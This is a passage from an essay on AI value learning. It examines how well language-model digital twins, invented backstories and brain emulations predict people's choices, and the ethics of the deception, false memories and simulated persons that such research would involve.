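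The interviews contain information about individuals, although the model could sometimes simply find an answer in the transcript. A transcript stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The model also needed much less than two hours of interview, since it still matched 67.1 per cent of answers with a random 80 per cent of the transcript removed.

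But the interviews did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given both the interview and the survey missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, about the same as guessing the group's average every time (0.28). People who played again differed from their own first choices by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. For value learning, this failure matters more than success on the survey, because people played the games for real money but only gave opinions in the survey.

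### New questions for digital twins

A model of a particular person is often called a digital twin. Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic preferences. On tasks held back from the model, the twins' normalised accuracy was 88 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the original version of Park and colleagues' study.

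Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would apply for a certain job or share a certain article, and asked the twins the same questions. Their measure of accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. They also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with people's:

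| What the model knows about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, but they helped the twins predict how people differed from one another. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, and the full twins predict 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

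The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people. They were also more favourable to technology, better informed and more rational than the people they represented. In one well-known experiment they strongly tended to keep the preselected option, but they did not show this tendency in a new experiment that tested for it. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the published result.

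Park and colleagues' results are better partly because they used a newer model. They checked for one of the faults that Peng and colleagues had found, that twins resemble the underlying language model more than the person. Simulations given both the interview and the survey matched the person 73 per cent of the time and a simulation of nobody in particular 64 per cent of the time, so they did not have this fault. But the check used a standard opinion survey, and questions about religion or politics are easier to answer from a life story than questions about a situation the person has never met.

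*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests predictions of people's personality from their writing, warns that a low average error does not show that a model represents individuals. If nearly everyone scores between 3 and 4 on a trait, a model can answer 3.5 every time and rarely be far wrong. In many of its tests, the models' predictions stayed close to such averages. GPT-4 did best, though only for some traits.

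### Lives that nobody lived

Everyone in these studies had really lived the life that the model read about. Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had a language model invent the lives as well. Their method, Anthology, works as follows:

1. A language model responds many times to the request "Tell me about yourself", and produces a different life story each time.
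2. The researchers give each story back to a language model and ask it for the character's age, income and other demographic facts.
3. They select a set of stories whose characters match the population they want to study.
4. They put the survey questions to the model once for each selected story.

Moon and colleagues report that the simulated answers can closely approximate those of real respondents. A later version, *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), adds detail by replacing the single request with a long interview, and a language model checks the invented answers for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026) makes the method easier to use through an open-source platform where researchers choose a population and questions and get simulated answers.

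Models of people make it easy to produce subjects with invented histories, however strange. But a match with survey results is weak evidence that the histories have the right effects. Suppose half of a population prefers solitude, and half of it grew up in crowded houses. A model in which everyone from a crowded house prefers solitude and everyone else prefers company would match the survey. So would a model with the opposite rule. Because the survey total is the same under both rules, researchers can't use it to learn how growing up in a crowded house affects people.

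### Effects or associations

A language model learns from text which facts about people tend to go together. If researchers change a teacher's biography so that she grew up at a boarding school instead of in a crowded house, the model may answer like the kind of person who goes to boarding school, rather than as this teacher would have answered if she had gone to one.

Invented figures show how large the error could be. Suppose 80 per cent of boarders in the training text come from rich families, compared with 20 per cent of other children. Suppose also that, whatever school they went to, 60 per cent of people from rich families prefer solitude and 30 per cent of everyone else does. Then 54 per cent of boarders prefer solitude (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 36 per cent of other people do. A model that learned these associations perfectly would predict a difference of 18 percentage points, although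 boarding school has no effect.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this error in a simpler setting. They asked a language model to act as a shopper and randomly varied the prices of 40 groceries. When a product's price was higher, the simulated shopper also gave higher answers when asked what it had cost last time or what a rival brand cost. In real shops, a high price usually does mean that similar products cost more, but the researchers wanted to change only one price. Because the other prices changed too, simulated demand first rose with the price and then fell, while demand among 991 real people only fell.

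Adding demographic details about the shopper improved the results but did not fix them. Telling the model about the experiment, so that it had no reason to infer anything else from the price, worked better and improved the results of every model tested.

Researchers could likewise tell a model that a coin toss sent the teacher to boarding school, so that the model would have no reason to give her richer parents. But a childhood is harder to change than a price, because the researchers do not want everything else to stay the same. The school should still affect her friendships, her ambitions and perhaps her choice of husband. The model has to keep her life before the school fixed and infer how the school changed what came after, which requires a good theory of how people develop.

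Even small changes to a character can have side effects. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) shows that changing one trait in a description can also change choices related to traits the description doesn't mention. *Belief-Sim* (2026) swaps the demographic details of simulated people and cautions that the resulting changes in their answers may not reflect real causes.

An invented past is an intervention on a person, so the most relevant evidence is on whether models can predict the effects of interventions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing beliefs and behaviour about the climate. Three language models predicted each person's answers almost as accurately as ordinary regression, with an average error of about 25 points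 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 23 for regression. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for regression. Regression had the advantage of being fitted to real participants' answers, and the language models were small and fairly old.

Imitating individuals better did not reliably improve predictions of effects. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best reproduced individual answers, errors in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine cases. The models did worst on what people actually did for the environment. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11 in the real data, but 0.39 or more among the simulated people, depending on the prompt. The simulated people acted on their stated beliefs much more consistently than real people do, so their choices would add little to what researchers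 could learn by asking about their beliefs.

Language models capture some causal relationships, perhaps because their training data includes memoirs, novels and psychology journals. Gui and Toubia cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 American experiments. The predicted effects were too large, but their correlation with the real effects was 0.85. In Park and colleagues' five experiments the correlation was 0.92, though the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large.

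Exaggeration of this kind would distort the debate between Dai and Shah. Being offered a mentor made German children 0.273 standard deviations more prosocial, and a simulation that exaggerated this 4.9 times would show an effect of 1.3 standard deviations. Researchers who relied on it would conclude that values depend on experience much more than they do, and Dai's objection would look stronger than it is.

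### Predicting an experiment before anyone knows the result

A better test would use natural experiments that are missing from a model's training data. The visa lotteries that could show how far emigration changes people's values would also be suitable here:

1. Researchers interview the applicants before the draw and build a model of each one.
2. They run each model twice, adding some years of life abroad in one run and some years at home in the other.
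3. They publish the predicted difference in values before anyone measures the real one.
4. Years later, they compare the prediction with the difference between real winners and losers.

The models would have to predict more accurately than simple baselines, including the prediction that nothing changes. Suppose emigration makes people 0.2 standard deviations more generous. A model that predicts 0.5 has the right direction but is off by 0.3, while a prediction of no change is off by only 0.2.

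Researchers have to wait for the results because models can repeat published ones from their training data. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet recognised a published climate experiment in 20 of 20 attempts. The studies of East and West Germans would be useless as a test, since a model could repeat their findings without being able to predict anything. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers who want to rule this out must train their own model, use one whose training data are public, or study events that they can show happened after the training data end.

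*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) takes this precaution, but it mainly predicts facts about people's present lives. It gives open models descriptions of Americans from a 2021 survey that postdates the models' training. It then calculates how many people's data an ordinary statistical method would need to match the models' accuracy, which is about 20 people for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. A language model's general knowledge can therefore be as useful as a small survey or almost useless, depending on the question.

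Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, came closer to testing an altered past. He gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o the biography of either an economist who had worked through the oil shocks and high inflation of the 1970s or one whose career began in the calm of the mid-2000s. With each biography, the models got the same data and forecast American inflation for 2021. Using the data available in April, forecasts made with the 1970s biography were 1.70 percentage points higher, and by October the gap had shrunk to 0.38 points.

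Real households differed in the same direction. In February 2021, Americans over 60 typically expected inflation of 4 per cent, and those under 40 expected 3 per cent. The gap grew to nearly two percentage points by mid-2021 and had almost disappeared by 2024, after younger people had lived through high inflation themselves.

This result is encouraging, but the test was not clean. Both models were trained on text about the inflation of 2021. Stevanović assumes that this raised both economists' forecasts equally, which would leave the gap between them unchanged. However, the experienced economist's biography mentions the oil embargo and the stagflation of the 1970s, which commentators often compared with 2021, so it may have led the model to use more of its training data about what happened that year. Stevanović replies that the gap should then have stayed the same all year. The training data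 may also have included the theory he was testing, which Malmendier and Nagel published in 2016. An inflation forecast is also a belief, so even a perfect result would not show that a model can predict how a different past changes someone's values.

### Simulating the brain itself

With a good enough emulation, researchers could distinguish effects from associations. If they ran the teacher's simulated brain through ten years in a crowded house, any change in its choices would be an effect of those years on that brain. The experiment would need no human participant, unless the emulation counts as one.

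The field is small and far from this goal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. In 1986, biologists published a map of the connections between a roundworm's roughly 300 neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of a fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons. When they activated the simulated cells that sense sugar, the signal reached the cells that start feeding. But every neuron followed the same simple rule, and the simulated fly could not learn because the connections did not change with experience. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, about 800,000 times as many as the simulation.

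Nobody has a complete map of a human brain's connections, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that a map would not be enough. It would leave out serotonin, dopamine and other chemicals that can change what a neuron does or silence a whole circuit. Even in the roundworm, such chemicals affect every neuron. The map would also leave out hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, which affect how aggressive people are. A sedative can calm an anxious person within minutes, probably without changing any connections.

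These omissions are especially serious for value learning because the chemicals strongly affect mood and motivation. An emulation without them might remember the cottage, the bungalow and the flat perfectly but not care where it lived. Engineers could try to simulate the chemistry too, but they would need far more data about each brain, possibly down to single molecules.

Mandelbaum also considers the theory that only biological brains can be conscious. If the theory is true and desires have to be felt, an emulation would have no desires. This objection is weaker here, because the theory is disputed and the researchers only need records of the choices the teacher would make, which an emulation could provide without feeling anything.

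Even a perfect copy of the teacher would contain only her real past. The main attraction of emulation is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how the whole brain works. But to replace her childhood with another, they would have to know which connections store it and what else those connections do. Her memories of home probably share connections with her idea of what a family is, her accent and her fear of dogs. Mandelbaum notes that decades after biologists mapped the roundworm's connections, they still had little idea what most of them do.

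The researchers could avoid editing memories by starting the emulation from the person as she is now, as Shah suggests, and letting it live through new experiences. But to give it a different childhood, they would need a model of how her brain grows and a scan of it from infancy, which they can no longer take because she is seventy.

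## Consent, deception and harm

Only the retired teacher's parents could have agreed to a scan of her brain when she was an infant. At seventy she can decide for herself whether to take part in an experiment, but her agreement means little if the researchers hide what they plan to do to her.

### Simulations that people know about

Shah's idea is easiest to justify when the teacher keeps her own memories and knows that the world is virtual. The researchers can describe the whole trial beforehand, and she can take off the headset whenever she likes. The trial could still distress her. In Slater and colleagues' version of Milgram's experiment, all the participants knew that the woman receiving the shocks was not real, but about half of those who could see her wanted to stop.

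Madary and Metzinger (2016) proposed a code of conduct for virtual reality in *Real Virtuality*. It covers informed consent, clinical risks and the limits of experimental environments for researchers, and long-term immersion, neglect of the social and physical environment, risky content and privacy for the general public. According to Mainz University's *First code of conduct for the use of virtual reality established*, they want long-term studies of how immersion affects people, and clear warnings to users about risks such as hallucinations and personality changes.

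Value learning would increase some of these risks. A trolley problem takes a few minutes in a headset, but a simulated year of retirement takes far longer. If that year changed the teacher's personality, it would also spoil the data, because her later choices would no longer show what she valued at the start. Privacy would matter more too. A full record of what she would do in any situation would include which flattery works on her and how much money would make her betray a friend.

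*Beyond Speculation About the Ethics of Virtual Reality* objects that articles on these issues rest on opinion rather than evidence. It criticizes Madary and Metzinger's article and a 2020 article by Slater and colleagues, which the critics themselves had worked on. If the critics are right, researchers can warn the teacher that long immersion might change her, but they can't tell her how likely that is. The researchers could start with an hour-long session, check on her a month later, and lengthen the sessions only if she is well.

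### Asking permission to invent a past

An invented past creates a conflict between two requirements:

1. For the teacher's consent to be valid, she must know beforehand that the researchers will invent her past, since this would matter to almost anyone's decision.
2. For her choices to show what someone with that past would want, she must not know during the trial that they have invented it.

Greenspan and Loftus (2022) describe the same difficulty in research on misinformation. If participants knew in advance which information was false, researchers could not study its true effects.

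The two requirements apply at different times, so they conflict only because people remember what they have agreed to. The researchers could therefore tell the teacher everything and then make her forget it, tell her only part of it, or explain it afterwards.

Shah's assumption allows the teacher to consent to a trial and then forget that she is in it, which is impossible in today's laboratories. She would know exactly what she was agreeing to, but she could not change her mind later, because someone who has forgotten that she is in a trial can't ask to leave it. The researchers could agree to stop under conditions that she sets in advance, but she would set them with her present values. For example, she might ask them to stop if she spends a month alone, which the woman with the boarding-school past would enjoy.

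If the researchers tell a participant only that they will mislead her about something, she can still withdraw. This warning might make her suspicious, but the evidence is mixed. *Trained but still tricked* cites work by Blank and Launay (2014) in which telling people that they had received misinformation roughly halved its influence on their reports, but in the paper's own experiment, lessons about false memories made no difference. Warnings can also make people doubt true memories, which would add errors to the records.

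A participant who is given only a vague warning also consents to very little. If she agrees to be misled about something, she probably expects a false explanation of a questionnaire, not a false childhood. The researchers could tell her that the deception concerns her own past, or her whole past, but the more precisely they describe it, the more likely she is to recognise it.

### Explaining the deception afterwards

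The British, American and Irish psychological associations require researchers to debrief people they have deceived, which means explaining what was false and why. Greene and colleagues quote the Irish code's instruction to "seek to remove any misconceptions and re-establish trust". After explaining that the story about the shopping centre was invented, they asked participants, both then and three days later, whether they still consented to the use of their data, and nobody withdrew. Such checks may be rare. In a review of misinformation research from 2016 to 2021, cited by Greene and colleagues, less than 1 per cent of papers reported checking that the debriefing had worked or letting people withdraw their data afterwards, though some researchers had done so without reporting it.

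People who agree afterwards to the use of their data have not thereby consented to what has already happened to them. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* discusses a case in which researchers told participants that they were testing a venue for events such as campus parties, while actors played out signs of a sexual assault. According to the paper, defenders of such deception accept it if no honest method could answer the question and the answer makes a significant contribution. Researchers should also reveal the deception as soon as possible and let people withdraw. They can often do this within the hour in an ordinary laboratory, but in a trial of ten simulated years they would have to keep the secret for what the teacher experiences as ten years.

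People who have been mildly deceived mostly do not mind. Murphy, Maher and colleagues (2023), in *How do participants feel about the ethics of rich false memory studies?*, surveyed 175 people from the shopping-centre experiment, including relatives who had supplied information. Most were very positive, and the vast majority said they would have taken part even if they had known the true aim. Greenspan and Loftus also found that participants had a better experience when the debriefing was fuller than usual. But the people most upset by the deception may have been the least likely to answer a follow-up survey, and the deception was only about a few frightening minutes in a shop.

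False memories can also harm people outside the experiment. Greene and colleagues point out that someone who falsely remembers being lost as a child might trust their parents less. They recommend debriefing the relatives too. If the teacher acquired a false memory of her sister bullying her, the researchers would owe her sister an explanation as well.

### Undoing a false memory

Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), who compared mild and heavy suggestion, also tried to remove the false memories they had created. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, they suggested two false events and two true ones to each person. According to FernUniversität in Hagen's *Memories of Something That Never Happened* (2021), the study had 52 participants, and the false events included getting lost on holiday and being attacked by a dog.

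The researchers asked people whether a memory might really come from a photograph or a family story, and explained that repeated questions about childhood can create false memories. They did not tell people which events were false, but the two techniques together brought the share of false memories back to its level at the first interview. True memories were much less affected, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove an invented past without damaging the real one.

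A year later, after the full explanation, Oeberst and colleagues found false memories in only 5 per cent of cases. Greene and colleagues report about a quarter for the same follow-up, but they also count people who accepted that the event had happened without remembering it.

A whole invented childhood might be harder to remove, because the researchers would have to make it vivid, and Greene and colleagues conclude that vivid false memories are harder to correct. The 13 people who still remembered getting lost after the explanation had rated the memory 3.9 out of 10 on average for qualities such as clarity and sound, compared with 2.7 for everyone else. But most of the others had never remembered the event. The 17 people who remembered it before the explanation had rated it 4.4 on average, so the memories that survived were not unusually vivid. The conclusion may be right, but these figures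 are weak evidence for it.

### What the public thinks

Some researchers have suggested planting false memories for people's own good, for example to help them eat better. Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016), in *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, asked American and British adults to imagine being morbidly obese and seeing a therapist, who talked with them about their childhood memories of food. In the scenario, they then began to eat better and lose weight. Months later the therapist admitted planting false memories, either of loving healthy foods such as broccoli or of being sick after eating unhealthy ones such as doughnuts.

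The 758 people who passed an attention check rated how much they agreed that this would be acceptable, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.93 for treating themselves and 3.78 for treating other people, both close to the midpoint of 4. Few people were probably this neutral, because the most common answer was complete rejection and a sizeable minority fully approved. In a second study, comments ranged from horror to enthusiasm.

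Academics disagree just as strongly. Nash and colleagues quote Sher, who wanted therapists to explore planting good memories under strict ethical and legal control, and Childress, who thought a democratic society would put itself in moral danger by even considering it.

The imaginary patients wanted to lose weight, and the deception helped them. A value-learning trial is harder to justify than the therapy because the teacher might get nothing from it, since most of the benefit would go to people the AI serves later. But the researchers could remove the false memories when the trial ended, whereas the therapist left them in place for months.

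People can also approve of a practice without wanting it for themselves. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of people said they would want the option of taking a drug to weaken the memory if they were victims of a violent crime, but only 18 per cent said they would take it. Even if most voters approved of value-learning trials, the researchers would still need the teacher's own consent.

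### Whose consent counts afterwards

Suppose the teacher agrees to a trial on condition that the researchers restore her real memories at the end. She then spends twenty simulated years with the boarding-school past. She comes to love solitude, writes two books and asks to keep the life she has. The researchers must then either restore her old memories against the wishes of the only woman they can now ask, or break their promise to the woman who agreed to the trial.

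If a person has spent only an afternoon in the simulation, their original instruction should probably be followed. A patient who asks her friends not to let her drive after a sedative wants them to ignore her when she later demands the keys. After twenty years, the later self has a much better claim to decide, because restoring the old memories would erase most of an adult life.

The later self's approval can't justify how the trial began, however, if the trial produced that approval. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, make this point about artificial minds trained to consent. The training has to start before the consent exists, so the consent comes too late to permit it.

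The researchers could use a person's data only if the earlier self had consented to the trial and the later self consented to the use of the records. But people whose values changed most would probably be the most likely to disagree with their earlier selves. If the researchers deleted those people's records, experience would seem to change values less than it does, and Dai's objection would look weaker than it is.

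Restoring the teacher's old memories also removes the best witness to what happened in the trial. Nash and colleagues mention a similar argument about drugs that weaken memories. Tenenbaum and Reese argue that memories of terrible experiences help society protect other people from them. If the simulated years had been cruel, the restored teacher could not warn the next volunteer, so someone independent of the researchers would have to watch the trial for her.

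### Simulated people

The researchers could run the trial on an emulation of the teacher's brain instead of on the teacher herself, but an emulation detailed enough to choose as she would might itself be a person.

Bradley and Saad describe Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds around 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. According to the science of her day she is conscious, and her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. To make her safe, the company puts her in false situations to see what she does. If it dislikes her choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this wrongs her. Seven of them seem especially relevant to value learning, and the last column applies them to a simulated teacher:

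| Wrong | What the company does to Emma | What researchers might do to a simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her | Start a life in order to record its choices |
| Suffering | Puts her through betrayal and bereavement to test her values | Have her sister die to see what she wants when she is grieving |
| Deception | Lets her think she has escaped into the real world | Let her think that her town and her childhood are real |
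| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs that conflict with its aims | Replace one set of formative memories with another |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts and behaviour | Record everything she does |
| Confinement | Keeps her in secure virtual worlds | Give her no way out of the simulation |
| Destruction | Deletes unwanted copies | End each run once they have the data |

The other three concern unpaid work, limits on Emma's abilities and her lack of political rights.

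Value learning would also require many runs. It can take around 400 runs from the same starting point to estimate, to within about five percentage points, the chance that the teacher accepts a job abroad. If each run lasts five minutes, resetting her resembles the patchy memory people have of the minutes before an operation. If each lasts ten years, the researchers create 4,000 years of experience to estimate one number, and every deleted copy has friendships that no other copy remembers. The researchers could store the copies instead of deleting them, but Bradley and Saad reply that this means creating more people, with no clear plan for what eventually happens to them.

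Nobody can be sure that an emulation would be conscious, since consciousness may require a biological brain. Bradley and Saad think the problem remains despite this uncertainty. They suggest it would be reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter about as much as an ordinary human's. Airlines and drinks companies are not allowed to impose risks anywhere near 1 per cent on their customers.

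Given Shah's numbers, even a 1 per cent chance that the emulations are people is alarming. A life with forty turning points has about a trillion possible pasts, so simulating them all would create an expected 11 billion people (0.01 × 2⁴⁰), more than are alive today. The actual number would probably be either about a trillion or zero, because all the runs would use the same kind of emulation. Someone who distrusts expected values could still think that a 1 per cent chance of mistreating a trillion people needs a very strong justification.

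### Happy copies and willing copies

One response is to give the simulated people good lives. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this hedonic offsetting, but doubts that it excuses a wrong. He points out that having once helped a colleague get a pay rise doesn't justify punching her. Bradley and Saad add that a happy life for one copy does nothing for another copy that has suffered.

Some repairs to Shah's proposal would make more of the simulated lives good. Dai's second stage uses only lives in which the person has the conditions she wants for thinking about her values, and Christiano expected his simulated person to build a pleasant place to work. But an AI may also need to know what the teacher would want in grief, poverty or pain, and to observe that directly it would have to put a copy of her through those experiences.

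Another response is to create minds that want to take part. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that longs to plunge into the sun and send back data. Bradley and Saad reply that making such a mind may be wrong, and that Emma's makers could not give her the right desires from the start. The idea also fails for value learning, because a simulated teacher whom the researchers have altered to enjoy the trial no longer has the original teacher's values.

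The real teacher could instead consent before the scan. If the copies kept her real memories, each would remember agreeing, which is better than having consent programmed into them. But she might have agreed because she expected to be the one who goes home afterwards, and none of the copies will. Copies with an invented childhood would not remember being asked.

### Predicting a person without creating one

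A model can predict someone's choices without containing anyone who could be harmed. Three numbers, 0 for the flat, 0.6 for the bungalow and 1 for the cottage, are enough to predict many of the teacher's choices between homes, and deleting them harms nobody. A more capable AI might predict that she would grieve for her sister without feeling anything itself, just as a doctor can predict that a broken hip will hurt without feeling the pain.

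But the three numbers can't be used to predict how she would live in a city where nobody works. The less familiar the situation, the more of her mind a model probably has to reproduce. On new questions, the answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented. A good emulation should do much better, but it is also the kind of model most likely to be a person. Nobody knows at what point between a digital twin and an emulation the moral risk begins. If feelings help to produce choices, the most accurate models may need to have them, though researchers might achieve the same accuracy without causing suffering if some process without feelings could produce the same choices.

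A model that does not copy a brain may still be unsafe. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to near-term successors of today's language models, some of which may have plausible signs of consciousness. Researchers could reduce the risk by starting with the simplest model that might answer a question, and using a more detailed one only if the simple one does not match real people's choices. This works for questions about moving house, but researchers simulate lives to study situations in which no real person has ever chosen, so there are no real choices to compare with the model's.

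### The case for going ahead

Collecting too little data can also do harm. If an AI chose homes for 8 billion people and got 1 per cent of them badly wrong, 80 million people would be badly housed, and they would not have consented to that either. Cutting the error rate to 0.9 per cent through trials with a few thousand volunteers would spare 8 million of them. The errors might also fall mostly on people who are already worse off, since the digital twins were less accurate for poorer and less educated people. This is a strong argument for short, mild trials in which volunteers agree to some deception and get a full explanation afterwards.

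It is a much weaker argument for trials that might create and mistreat billions of people. Bradley and Saad consider similar defences of Emma's makers, who might claim that a less scrupulous company would otherwise get there first, or that without the tests an unsafe emulation might take power from humanity. They accept that such a defence could succeed in principle, but point out that people have often excused atrocities by appealing to the interests of their own group, and that when companies all hurry for fear of less scrupulous rivals, each gives the others a reason to hurry.

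The case for going ahead also depends on whether more records of choices would correct the AI's errors. If the AI puts the teacher in the wrong home because it has never seen anyone like her choose, more simulated lives could help. But if it mistakes her fear of gambling for a considered preference, or the reverse, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no number of simulated lives would correct the error without a better model of how people make mistakes. The researchers would then have deceived or deleted her copies without making the real teacher better off.
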